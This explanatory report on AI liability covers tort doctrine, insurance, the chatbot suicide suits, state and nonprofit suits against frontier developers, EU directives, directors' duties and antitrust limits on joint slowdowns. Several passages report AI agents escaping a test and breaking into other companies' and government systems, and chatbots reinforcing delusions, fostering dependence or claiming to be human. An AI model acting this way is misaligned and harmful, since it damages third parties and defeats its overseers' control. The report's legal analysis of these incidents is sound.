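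*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that this is unlikely to work. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so may violate the constitutional right to due process. Suitable smaller accidents may be hard to find, and developers would learn little from the damages about which risks to reduce. The paper proposes instead that the government insure against the largest disasters and charge developers according to the risk. In the example, a developer would pay 50 at the start instead of 500 after an accident that might never occur.

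Weil partly accepts the legal objection. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and no precedent bases them on harm that did not happen, so he thinks legislation is more likely than court decisions to put his plan into effect. A law could also announce the penalties in advance, without waiting for a case as courts must.

Both plans need someone to estimate the chance of a disaster. A premium based on the estimate of the risk from competition in Saeri and colleagues' expert survey would be at least 47 times as high as one based on the forecasting tournaments, though some tournaments defined catastrophe more strictly. An advantage of the government's plan is that one specialised agency could make and revise the estimate, whereas each jury would make its own.

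Other critics object to giving liability so large a role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers put other people at risk. His reply is strongest where regulators do not know which precautions to require, since a liable developer has to find them for itself, and weaker for a disaster that comes without warning.

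Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises the cost of insurance as an objection to strict liability. Many people already have insurance against injury. Under strict liability, they would pay for coverage again through higher prices that cover companies' premiums, and the extra expense could exceed the value of the added safety. The objection is persuasive for ordinary injuries, but it is weaker for catastrophes because household insurance would not cover much of the harm, so little coverage would be duplicated.

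*Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue 2026) argues that whether strict liability should apply depends on what risk remains after reasonable care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Logue would not make the provider of an AI financial adviser pay for every loss, because the provider cannot control the market and nobody can insure against a general market fall. An AI system that could cause a catastrophe would be just as hard to insure, but its developer can do much to reduce the risk. Logue counts uninsurability against strict liability, while Weil treats it as the reason to charge developers before a catastrophe happens.

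### Whether liability changes what firms develop

A rule strict enough to stop dangerous projects could also stop useful ones. The management scholar Michael Porter wrote in 1990 that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". Later evidence supports a more favourable view of liability.

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Higher liability costs were associated with more research spending when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. Liability makes a new product more expensive to sell, but it also gives firms a reason to invent safer ones. Because the study compared different firms at one time, other differences between them could explain some of the relationship.

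The clearest evidence that liability can harm innovation comes from medical implants, the case Gans cites. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies what happened after Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 following widespread problems with its products. Patients could not collect from Vitek, so they sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Suppliers then became reluctant to sell materials to any maker of implants. Patenting on other kinds of implant fell by 36% relative to other medical devices, and American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad.

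DuPont's own patenting on plastics did not fall. Implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business, so leaving the market cost them little. A supplier that expects to earn $1 from implant makers and sees a 1% chance of paying $500 in damages, an expected loss of $5, will stop selling even if the implants are worth far more than $5 to patients. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually after four or five years. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

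The implant case resulted partly from the judgment-proof problem, because the lawsuits reached DuPont only after Vitek could not pay. Galasso and Luo think the same could happen in AI, where many start-ups depend on a few large suppliers. A developer that earns little from a risky use of its model, such as medical advice, might refuse to serve that market. The refusal would be a loss if the start-ups' products were useful, but a gain if the developer had correctly identified a danger that the start-ups ignored.

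Lawsuits against manufacturers themselves seem to do less damage to innovation. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the sued firms were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product of the type involved in the suit. Applications recovered soon after the case ended, products of other types were unaffected, and the firms did not patent less. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones.

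All of this evidence comes from industries with many injured customers and from firms that usually survived long enough to respond. It supports the view that liability can make products safer without stopping innovation in general. It is a much weaker guide to how liability would affect a technology whose first serious accident could be a catastrophe, and claims against AI developers are too recent to provide better evidence.

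### Payments that nobody foresees

Liability deters a firm only if its managers expect to pay. If the managers of the earlier company that owned 5,000 put the risk at 1 in 10,000, they expect to pay only 0.5 and will not spend 6 on the precaution under either rule. A court that applies the Hand test using the true risk of 1 in 100 will find them negligent, but only after the harm has happened.

Compulsory insurance can correct this mistake because the insurer's estimate replaces the managers'. It also turns an unlikely future loss into an annual expense. Unlike a 1% chance of disaster, a premium of 50 makes a department miss its budget. Cyert and March's theory predicts that managers would then look for ways to reduce the premium and so find the precaution.

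Weil's punitive damages could have a similar effect after the first smaller accident, but managers who had not expected them would have taken too much risk until then.

Courts have biases too. Galasso and Luo describe research on hindsight bias, in which people who know that someone was injured think the danger should have been obvious. Careful firms may then lose negligence cases they should have won. In an experiment by Viscusi, judges preferred older products with known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. A firm that anticipates such judgments may keep selling the older, more dangerous product.

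An insurer can also be wrong, especially about a technology with no record of disasters. If the insurer agrees with the managers that the risk is 1 in 10,000, it will charge 0.5, and the company will go ahead fully insured. A regulator who knew the true risk could still order the precaution or forbid the project, and the order would work even if neither the company nor its insurer believed in the danger.

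## Who can be held liable: legal doctrines and the cases against AI developers

An AI developer has to pay for harm only if someone can prove a claim that the law recognises. Few statutes deal specifically with harm from AI, so claimants mostly rely on rules that judges developed in cases about barges, cars and explosives. The table applies four of these rules to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company.

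| Type of claim | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty in a case like the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused foreseeable harm | Courts often refuse damages for purely financial loss |
| Defective product | The product had a defect that caused the harm | OpenAI was testing the models, not selling them |
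| Abnormally dangerous activity | The harm came from an uncommon activity that stays highly dangerous even with reasonable care | Better monitoring might have prevented the break-in |
| Unfair business practice (California) | The practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent and cost the claimant money or property | Private claimants can get a court order or their money back, but not damages |

### Negligence and foreseeable harm

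A company cannot defend itself against a negligence claim just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but an AI developer that skips tests because its rivals do could still be found negligent.

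OpenAI's own account of the break-in would help a claimant prove carelessness, because it shows that staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier and that the company had monitors it did not use in these tests.

The harm must also be of a kind that a reasonable company could have foreseen. A woman suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The outcome may depend on how broadly the court describes the danger. With hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI could easily foresee that somebody would ask for help with violence, but it could foresee a particular attack only if the user's messages revealed his intentions.

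Even victims who prove carelessness may recover nothing, because American courts usually refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses. After a gas leak at Aliso Canyon near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out temporarily and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company. Suppose an AI-driven cyberattack destroys equipment worth 100 and costs firms elsewhere 2,000 in lost sales. Under this rule, a negligent developer would owe only 100, or about 5% of the harm, even if it could afford to pay for all of it.

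### Defective products

Under strict product liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but the product must have had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings. Many American states require a claimant who blames the design to show that a safer one was feasible. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that this is hard for AI because nobody wrote the specific line of code that produced a harmful answer. A claimant can still point to safeguards around the model, such as a filter that ends a dangerous conversation, as a safer design.

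California also lets claimants argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the family in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes this argument about ChatGPT. But in a 1994 case about a car crash, the state's Supreme Court limited this argument to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI could reply that customers have no settled expectations about how a language model should respond in a crisis.

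A manufacturer may also argue that nobody could have known of the danger when it sold the product. In California this is a defence to a failure-to-warn claim, but it depends on what scientific knowledge could have revealed, not on what the company knew. AI developers have weakened this defence by publishing so much about what could go wrong. They could still use it for a specific failure that nobody had predicted.

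Product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, so it can cover part of the danger from AI models in use but mostly misses the danger from training new ones. For example, a model that escapes during an internal test has not reached any customer.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities does not require a sale or a defect. Judges have traditionally applied it to activities such as blasting, where people can get hurt however careful the operator is. In 1990 the judge Richard Posner refused to extend it to a company that had shipped a toxic chemical by rail. A tank car had leaked near Chicago, and the cleanup cost almost $1 million. Posner reasoned that careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough.

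By the same reasoning, a court might decide that the Hugging Face break-in called for a negligence claim, since OpenAI's own analysis suggests that better monitoring would have given the company time to react. A claimant would have a better case for strict liability if a model caused harm even with every known safeguard in place. Developers' admissions that they cannot yet reliably control their systems would support that claim. Courts would also have to decide whether the activity is uncommon. Chatbot use is now common, but only a few companies train frontier models.

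### Harm through a user or an AI agent

In many AI cases, someone or something other than the developer does the final harmful act. A third party's crime can break the chain of causation, but usually not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A developer that removed a safeguard against bomb-making could hardly argue that a bomber's crime broke the chain. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act too, with exceptions, so causation is an important issue in the chatbot cases.

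An AI agent is not a legal person, so a claimant cannot sue it, but its developer could argue that the agent's unexpected behaviour was the true cause of the harm. Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. A developer can still raise other defences, such as that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that the user was at fault.

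Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a new model raises the number of successful cyberattacks of a certain type from 10 a year to 16, and victims cannot tell whether an attacker used it. The model caused 6 of the 16 attacks, or 38%, so every victim loses and the developer pays nothing. If the number of attacks rose to 25, the share would be 60%. Every victim could then win, and the developer would pay for all 25 attacks although its model caused only 15. Chat records avoid this problem by showing what a model told a user, which is one reason claims over chatbots are easier to bring than claims over anonymous attacks.

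### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that imitate fictional characters and other people. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, and Google, their former employer.

The judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida treats Garcia's allegations as true, as courts must at that stage, so it is not a finding that anyone was at fault. The defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all the claims. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The defendants had compared chatbot output to video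 games and social media without explaining why the comparison held.

They also argued that the app was a service and so outside product liability law. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed within it. One alleged defect was that the chatbots behaved like people and even insisted that they were real. Design and ideas may be hard to separate, because a model's design determines what it is likely to write.

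Conway allowed two claims against Google, although it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and essential computing services, which could make it liable as the maker of a defective component. She also alleged that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI distribute a dangerous product, a claim that requires actual knowledge. Her evidence included research by Google's own staff into the dangers of a chatbot that De Freitas and Shazeer had developed at Google and that the company had refused to release.

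Google's caution in 2021 therefore became a reason to let the case against it proceed. A company that investigates a danger may be worse off in court than one that never looked, at least where liability depends on actual knowledge. Negligence law reduces this problem because a company can be liable for dangers it should have known about.

Garcia also alleged that the founders had set up Character.AI to get around Google's safety rules. Google rehired the founders in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. If courts accept claims like this, a rich company will find it harder to leave a risky product to a small company that cannot pay damages.

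No jury decided whether any of this was true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, without disclosing the terms. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the ruling as part of a trend in which courts judge software by how it functions. But *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this one may give claimants "false hope". Other courts need not follow the ruling, which came from a single trial judge.

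### Raine and the other ChatGPT cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists claims for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, and for wrongful death and unfair competition. The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety tests on its GPT-4o model into a week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that Adam misused ChatGPT and that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help.

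If the allegation about the tests is true, the case would be direct evidence of racing. OpenAI's internal documents could show whether managers knew what they were giving up, which outsiders can rarely learn without a lawsuit.

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) joined *Raine* with 11 similar cases in February and paused all 12 until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported joining them, but the Raines objected. The claimants who asked for the cases to be joined argue that ChatGPT's memory, human manner and habit of agreeing with users made people psychologically dependent on it. One of the 12 cases concerns a woman whose son killed her, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Because she was a bystander, her case is closer than the others to the harm that competition between developers could do to outsiders.

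*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits filed in San Francisco on 14 October. The organisation behind them expected them to join the others. The families were still pursuing their cases in early December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

### Suits by the states

Also on 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. They mainly accuse it of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. A state that accuses a company of misleading customers does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, so this accusation avoids the hardest questions about causation.

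Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints also cite OpenAI's pledge to use more of its computing power for safety research, which the states say it did not keep. If a court agrees that this misled customers, voluntary safety commitments will become more credible because breaking one will cost money, though companies may also respond by promising less.

Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after this request and would not resume without more safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in had already given OpenAI a reason to pause, so the timing does not show that the lawsuit caused the pause.

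### The suit to stop new models

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups went further and asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing new models. The groups are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law.

This law allows a court to stop a business practice that breaks some other law. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

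- letting AI systems improve themselves
- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- releasing advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing AI that breaks into other people's computers
- releasing AI that its developer may be unable to contain

According to Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), the groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal wrong that covers widespread harm or danger. In their view, the companies' conduct puts people's health at risk and disrupts owners' use of what belongs to them, such as their computers.

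The complaint alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped in July, and that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library and got into an Australian government health database. It quotes Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go very badly. Some of these facts come from the companies, so much of the argument is likely to be about the law. The broadest allegation, that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm, will be harder to prove.

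Private claimants under this law must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided that the spending served the organisation's existing mission and was not just preparation for the lawsuit.

The claim about hacking is probably the strongest, because laws already forbid unauthorised access to computers. But those laws generally apply to people who act knowingly, and OpenAI says it did not intend the break-in. The claim against superintelligence research is weaker, because no statute forbids it and the groups would have to persuade the court that the research is a nuisance in itself.

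Two earlier California cases show that nuisance law is unpredictable. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing the danger. But Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a state appeals court refused to revive school districts' nuisance and negligence claims against Meta, Google and other social media companies over children's mental health.

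The groups want the court to forbid more capable systems and to stop AI from conducting or directing research into them on its own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Such an order would resemble the common rule in Gan's model, because it would bind all five companies and so put none at a disadvantage to the others. It would not bind developers outside the case, including those in China, and existing models would stay in use. A judge would also have to define "more capable" and supervise five companies' research. California courts sometimes decline cases that would make them act as regulators.

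Bot Mutiny found that no defendant had filed a response by 13 November and Meta had declined to comment. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026) describes a suit that makes the opposite complaint against some of the same companies, alleging that they broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down.

### The European directives

European Union legislation has settled some questions that American courts are still deciding. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. Information does not count as a product, so European courts may have the same difficulty Conway had in separating a chatbot's design from its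 output.

A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. To make this easier, the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Both rules would help a family suing over an opaque model.

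A manufacturer can escape liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may limit this defence. For software that the manufacturer still controls after it goes on sale, for example through updates, the period over which that knowledge is judged can run until that control ends. An AI company that keeps running and updating a model therefore cannot rely on ignorance at launch if later research exposes the danger.

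The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial harm. Only individuals can claim, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. Like American product law, it also does not cover models that a company is still testing internally.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 to cover fault-based claims, including those by businesses. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims still depend on the national laws of the 27 member states.

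### Proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed a liability law for AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI as of 4 December. Liability is most prominent in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. The bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would apply to a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim was not a customer and the developer had not intended the attack.

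The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. The other proposals are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which would set no binding federal safety standards. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

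Earlier bills differed on whether to expand or limit developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in 2025, would let people sue AI developers in federal court under product liability rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from some claims over tools that professionals use, such as medical software, if they published certain information about their models.

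California requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, which carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation and gives victims no new right to damages. The penalty is small for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing power. But a published plan could help a claimant show that a developer ignored its own precautions.

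### What directors must monitor

Shareholders can sue a company's directors for harming the company through bad decisions, but they seldom win. Under the business judgment rule in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, with adequate information and for the company's benefit. Companies can also exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith. Directors who sincerely underestimate the danger of a technology therefore face little risk of personal liability.

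Directors face a greater risk of liability if they never tried to find out about problems at their company. In a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark, a Delaware judge held that boards must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting legal violations to them. Later rulings made directors liable if they fail to create any such system, or if they create one and deliberately ignore its warnings. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the most important risk in the business.

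Boeing shareholders used the same reasoning to sue the company's directors over the 737 MAX. In September 2021 a Delaware judge let the case proceed on allegations that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. The shareholders also alleged that directors had treated the Lion Air crash as a public relations problem and had not seriously considered grounding the plane. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on its behalf. The passengers' families had to bring their own claims.

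The Caremark duty requires a board to monitor the company, but it does not require the board to choose the safer option. In 2009 a court dismissed most of a suit alleging that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about risky mortgages. The court reasoned that misjudging a business risk differs from failing to watch for illegal conduct. An AI company's board that reads its safety reports and knowingly accepts a 1% chance of disaster has probably met its Caremark duty if the project is legal.

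Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, even if the fine would be smaller than the profit. A statute that forbids training a model without certain safeguards would therefore constrain a board more than a rule that only makes the company pay for accidents, because directors can lawfully treat expected damages as a cost. Even the voluntary White House Accord could expose directors to liability. If a board committee receives an alarming safety report under the Accord and does nothing, shareholders can use the record in court.

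### Whether directors must put profit before safety

There is some support for the common claim that the law forces directors to maximise profit. In 1919 a Michigan court ordered Ford to pay a large dividend after Henry Ford said he wanted to use the money to employ more people and lower prices. In 2010 the founders of Craigslist lost a Delaware case over a measure they had taken against eBay, a minority shareholder. They had openly defended it as a way to preserve the site's public-service culture, but the judge held that directors of an ordinary company may not reject shareholder value as its goal.

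In practice, these cases leave boards much freedom. A shareholder of the Chicago Cubs sued because the baseball team refused to install lights and play profitable night games. An Illinois court dismissed the case in 1968, although the team's president was allegedly more concerned about the neighbourhood than about profit. The court reasoned that a decline in the neighbourhood might hurt the team in the long run. Directors of AI companies who delay a model can usually give a stronger reason, since an accident could bring lawsuits, strict regulation or lost customers. Google, an ordinary profit-seeking company, held back its chatbot in 2021 partly on safety grounds.

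This justification fails when almost all of the harm would fall on outsiders. In the original example, the company stands to earn 10 and has an expected loss of only 2, while the expected harm to others is 50. Directors who considered only their shareholders would go ahead. A court would probably not punish them for refusing if they gave a plausible business reason, but they could not safely announce that they were sacrificing profit for the public.

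Many shareholders own stock in hundreds of companies and would lose money if one of them harmed the wider economy. James McRitchie sued Meta's directors, arguing that they should consider how the company's conduct affected its shareholders' other investments. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2024, ruling that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations. Their directors could reject the project in the example and openly give the expected harm of 50 as the reason. But they could probably also approve it, because Delaware law accepts any informed and disinterested balancing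 decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over how directors balance these interests, and in a listed company they need to hold about $2 million of stock or 2% of the shares, whichever is less.

OpenAI has a stricter obligation. When Delaware's attorney general accepted its restructuring in October 2025, the terms required directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. These terms contradict the claim that the law makes OpenAI's board put profit first. Directors could still decide that the mission itself requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

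In May 2026, a jury rejected Elon Musk's $150 billion suit over OpenAI's departure from its original mission (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit failed because he had waited too long to file it, according to a commentator quoted by Techopedia, so the verdict did not settle how far such a mission binds a company.

The stronger pressure to put profit first comes from investors. In most companies shareholders elect the directors, who can lose their seats for being too cautious even if no court would hold them liable. Anthropic has limited this pressure by giving the power to choose a majority of its board to a trust whose members own no shares in the company. Anthropic still depends on investors for the money to train its next models.

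## Antitrust law and agreements to hold a technology back

A board that wants to slow down but fears that investors will punish it for falling behind has good reason to want its rivals to slow down too. But an agreement among them to do so may be illegal under the Sherman Act of 1890, America's main antitrust statute, which forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone can usually improve its products as slowly as it likes.

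The law treats one AI developer's decision to delay a model differently from a joint delay by all developers, because a joint delay leaves customers with no better competitor to switch to.

A joint delay can also be profitable when the technology is safe. Suppose three developers each plan to spend 30 on a new model, but none will earn more because customers will stay divided among them as before. If all three wait a year, each saves 30 and its customers go without a better model. The developers' willingness to slow down together is therefore poor evidence that they are worried about safety.

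### Two ways of judging an agreement

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", including agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. A plaintiff does not have to show that such an agreement hurt competition, and the defendants cannot argue that its terms were reasonable.

Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

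It is unclear which test would apply to an AI slowdown. A slowdown resembles a limit on output, but it restricts how fast products improve rather than how many the companies sell. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to condemn unfamiliar arrangements outright, and courts usually apply the milder test to limits that a legitimate joint project needs. Two developers that build a safety test together and agree to finish it before releasing a model have a better defence than two that only agree to release nothing before July.

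A company that guesses wrong about whether an agreement is legal could owe large damages. Suppose a slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $10 each, or $200 million in total. The law triples antitrust damages, so the defendants would owe $600 million. The plaintiffs could collect the full amount from any one defendant, and that company could not make the others pay a share.

### Safety as a justification

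In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society's ethics code forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so defendants could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

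This is a serious obstacle to a joint slowdown meant to protect outsiders. Suppose an agreement makes products worse for customers, a loss of 10, but spares other people 50 in expected harm. Society gains 40, but a court that follows the engineers' case would count only the customers' loss.

Safety can still help justify an agreement if it makes competition work better. Customers who cannot judge how often a chatbot gives bad legal advice may benefit from a common test that lets them compare products. That argument applies much better to the ordinary errors in Tsoy's model than to a catastrophe.

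Lower courts have occasionally gone further. In 1983, an appeals court allowed a defence based on genuine concern for patients when chiropractors sued the American Medical Association for telling doctors not to work with chiropractors. The association still lost, partly because it could have protected patients in ways that restricted competition less, such as public education. AI developers that jointly limited their speed would probably have to explain, in the same way, why shared tests would not have been enough.

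Courts also have reason to distrust safety claims made by competitors. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring in buildings. Makers of steel pipe said plastic pipe gave off toxic fumes in a fire, and they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies in 1988, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*.

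### Carmakers and cleaner exhaust

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce smog. They shared patents on this equipment without royalties and, according to the complaint, agreed to install it only on common dates. In 1964 the carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent suppliers, the carmakers fitted exhaust controls to the 1966 models.

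The carmakers presented their cooperation as a way to solve a public problem sooner, but a company that must give its invention to its rivals gains little by inventing first. Slower progress on smog equipment left people breathing dirtier air. Gan's proposal to publish AI research immediately relies on the same disincentive, but uses it to slow a dangerous race.

The case was settled in October 1969. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine, but promised not to restrain each other's work on pollution equipment and to license their existing patents free of charge. No court decided whether they had conspired. Antitrust law can punish an agreement without compensating the bystanders it harms. Farmers whose crops had suffered from smog later claimed antitrust damages, but an appeals court ruled in 1973 that they could not collect because they were not in the market where competition had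 been weakened.

The European Commission went further against German carmakers in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. A car with a larger tank can inject more AdBlue and remove more nitrogen oxides. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies coordinated the size of their tanks and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue their cars would use. The Commission found that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but had agreed not to compete on doing so.

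The European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted their part. The Commission reduced the fines partly because this was its first cartel decision based only on restricting technical development. The European treaty explicitly forbids agreements that limit technical development, so the Commission did not have to treat slower improvement as a limit on output. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as a standard for the AdBlue filler neck.

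In both cases the companies were accused of holding back a technology that protects outsiders, so more competition would also have meant less harm. A slowdown in frontier AI would instead hold back a technology that may endanger outsiders. A closer precedent is from 1999, when the European Commission approved an agreement among makers of most of Europe's washing machines to stop selling the least efficient ones. The Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of better machines. However, buyers also saved on electricity, so the decision did not test an agreement that helped only outsiders.

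### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide.

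The plaintiffs say that the companies largely reached their agreement on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals. They argue that a slowdown makes a paid subscription worth less, because the product improves more slowly than under competition. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

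The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required antitrust plaintiffs to state facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough alone. Executives who praise the same essay on the same day may simply share its author's worry. The plaintiffs also allege that the coordination began months earlier (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*). Records of private meetings about release dates would be much stronger evidence than public posts.

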